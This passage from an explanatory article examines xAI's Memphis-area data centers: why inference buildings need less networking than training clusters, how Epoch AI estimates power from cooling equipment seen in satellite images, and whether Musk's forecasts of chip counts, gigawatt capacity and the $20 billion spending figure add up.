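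In training, all the chips have to combine their results before any of them can begin the next step, so a single slow connection can hold up the entire run. The network therefore has to carry data at high speed between any two racks in the building, through several layers of switches. A full-speed network with three layers of switches needs roughly three cables for each chip:

220,000 chips × 3 = 660,000 cables

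Many of these connections are too long for copper, so they use optical fiber. Each end of a fiber needs a transceiver, a small device that converts electrical signals to light and back.

For inference, a small group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model. Nvidia sells the GB200 and GB300 in racks of 72 chips joined by fast copper connections. One rack, or a few, can process a question typed into Grok without using the rest of the building. A building with 210,000 chips has about 2,900 racks, and most of them never need to exchange data with one another. The network mainly carries questions and answers, and text takes up very little capacity. If a rack fails, the others continue working.

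This is a simplification, because some inference systems split one request across several racks, which then need fast links too, but they don't need full-speed links across the entire building.

The difference matters to xAI because, as iXBT reported in late September, optical links and network equipment were the main limit on adding chips to Colossus 2, which xAI could do in blocks of up to 110,000. An inference building uses less of that equipment, so xAI can fill it sooner or save the parts for Gun Range. This may be why Musk gave Spam an opening date only a month after Gun Range's, even though Spam's plans became public later.

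### How Epoch AI estimates power from satellite images

Musk's chip counts are hard to verify, and the best independent check is Epoch AI's estimates, which are based mainly on cooling capacity. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the building must remove that heat as fast as the chips produce it. A data center's cooling capacity is therefore close to the most power its computers can use.

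The cooling equipment is easy to see from above because it stands on the roof or around the building. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and, where possible, the fans on each one. It then multiplies the count by the capacity of each type.

This method produced a close estimate for Colossus 2's first cluster. SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers there in August 2025 and estimated that they provided about 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX's stock-market filing later listed the cluster at 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts.

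Epoch AI also looks at power equipment, permits, company filings and drone images. For June 2026, these methods gave slightly different results:

| Method | Estimate for Colossus 2 |
|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | About 850 megawatts |
| Power equipment | About 900 megawatts |
| SpaceX's filing, GPU servers only | About 830 megawatts |
| Epoch AI's published figure for IT power | 946 megawatts |

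The published figure is 5 percent higher than the physical check based on power equipment and 11 percent higher than the one based on cooling. This suggests an error of about 10 percent, which is good for an estimate from space.

The method works less well for timing. An estimate can be too high because cooling equipment can stand idle for weeks before the chips arrive, or too low if xAI has added equipment since the last clear image. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, the same as in June. That put it behind a data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. By November 27 the estimate was 1,246 megawatts, which Epoch AI ranks as the largest capacity of any AI data center in the world. xAI probably didn't add all 300 megawatts in those three weeks. Much of the increase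 may come from Minihard, which Musk had expected to start running in early October.

### Musk's forecast of a doubling

Epoch AI projected 1,776 megawatts for March 2027. In early December, Musk said that the 1,246-megawatt figure would roughly double in 30 days, to about 2,500 megawatts by early January.

His chip plan does add up to that. The buildings would hold 1.19 million chips with Gun Range and Spam included. Epoch AI's June estimate of 946 megawatts for 440,000 chips works out to 2.15 kilowatts of IT power per chip:

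1,190,000 chips × 2.15 kilowatts = about 2,560 megawatts

The schedule is much less believable. The fastest growth Epoch AI has recorded at Colossus 2 was 456 megawatts in the ten weeks to June 15, or about 195 megawatts per 30 days. Musk's forecast requires more than six times that rate. xAI could grow that fast if it has already installed most of the equipment and only has to switch it on. But 2,500 megawatts of IT power would require at least 3,000 megawatts including cooling, slightly more than xAI's turbines and the full gigawatt Musk expects from TVA could supply together.

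Musk has made a similar forecast for this site before. In January 2026 he spoke of 1 gigawatt at Colossus 2, but satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to ServerNews. Epoch AI's estimate reached 946 megawatts in June. He was right about the size but about five months early, and the same may be true of his latest forecast.

His forecast also helps estimate how much of Gun Range was running in early December. At 2.15 kilowatts per chip, 1,246 megawatts is enough for about 580,000 chips. Musk's September schedule called for 770,000 by early October and 990,000 by the end of November. If he started from Epoch AI's figure, xAI was well behind that schedule, and Gun Range was at most partly running. If Epoch AI had missed newer equipment, Gun Range could be further along, but then the 1.19 million chips wouldn't be enough to double the site's actual power.

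### Checking the 2 gigawatts

In January, the governor's press release promised that MACROHARDRR would bring xAI's computing power in the area to nearly 2 gigawatts. SpaceX's filing provides a simple way to estimate the building's own share, because it lists a cluster of 110,000 GB300s at 220 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts per chip:

220,000 chips × 2 kilowatts = 440 megawatts

That figure covers only the GPU servers. At Epoch AI's estimate of 2.15 kilowatts per GPU, which includes other computing equipment, MACROHARDRR has about 470 megawatts of IT power. By either estimate, the building accounts for less than a quarter of the promised total.

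The table also includes power estimates for the other buildings, based on the same 2.15 kilowatts per chip. Colossus 1 has older chips, so its figure is calculated by subtracting the 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 from Epoch AI's September estimate for both Memphis-area sites. That estimate was 1.29 gigawatts, according to Heffernan.

| Building | Chips | IT power | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
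| Colossus 1 | 230,000 | 340 megawatts | 340 megawatts |
| Macrohard | 330,000 | 710 megawatts | 1,050 megawatts |
| MACROHARDRR | 220,000 | 470 megawatts | 1,530 megawatts |
| Minihard | 220,000 | 470 megawatts | 2,000 megawatts |
| Gun Range and Spam | 420,000 | 900 megawatts | 2,900 megawatts |

The three data centers that xAI had announced by January add up to about 1.5 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of the 2 gigawatts it promised. xAI needed Minihard, in Tennessee, to make up the difference. The three alone could reach 2 gigawatts only if the promised figure included power for cooling, which would raise their total to between 1.8 and 2.3 gigawatts.

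The sources disagree about whether xAI had reached 2 gigawatts by early December. SpaceX put its "nameplate compute capacity" at 1.4 gigawatts on June 30 and 1.7 on September 30, according to EconoTimes. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, expected nearly 2 gigawatts by the end of October and 2.5 to 3 by the end of the year. Epoch AI's November estimate for Colossus 2 and its earlier one for Colossus 1 total about 1.6 gigawatts.

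The two measures were close in June, when Epoch AI's total was 1.29 gigawatts, so SpaceX doesn't seem to use a very different definition. The gap in the fall may come mostly from the delay in Epoch AI's updates. xAI therefore probably had between 1.6 and 2 gigawatts in early December, close to the promised level or already there. The press release had set no deadline for reaching that level.

Musk's version of the promise, almost 2 gigawatts of "training compute", is further from being met. Much of the computing power exists, but xAI isn't using all of it to train Grok. Anthropic now rents Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and Spam is for inference.

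Epoch AI's cost estimates also allow a rough check of the $20 billion. Between April and June 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by $17.2 billion as it counted another 220,000 GB300s. MACROHARDRR has as many GB300s, so filling it would have cost about $17 billion. At that price, the 640,000 chips planned for all three Southaven data centers would cost about $50 billion. These figures come from a model rather than xAI's accounts, but they suggest that the company could spend more than $20 billion in Southaven well before it fills Gun Range and Spam.
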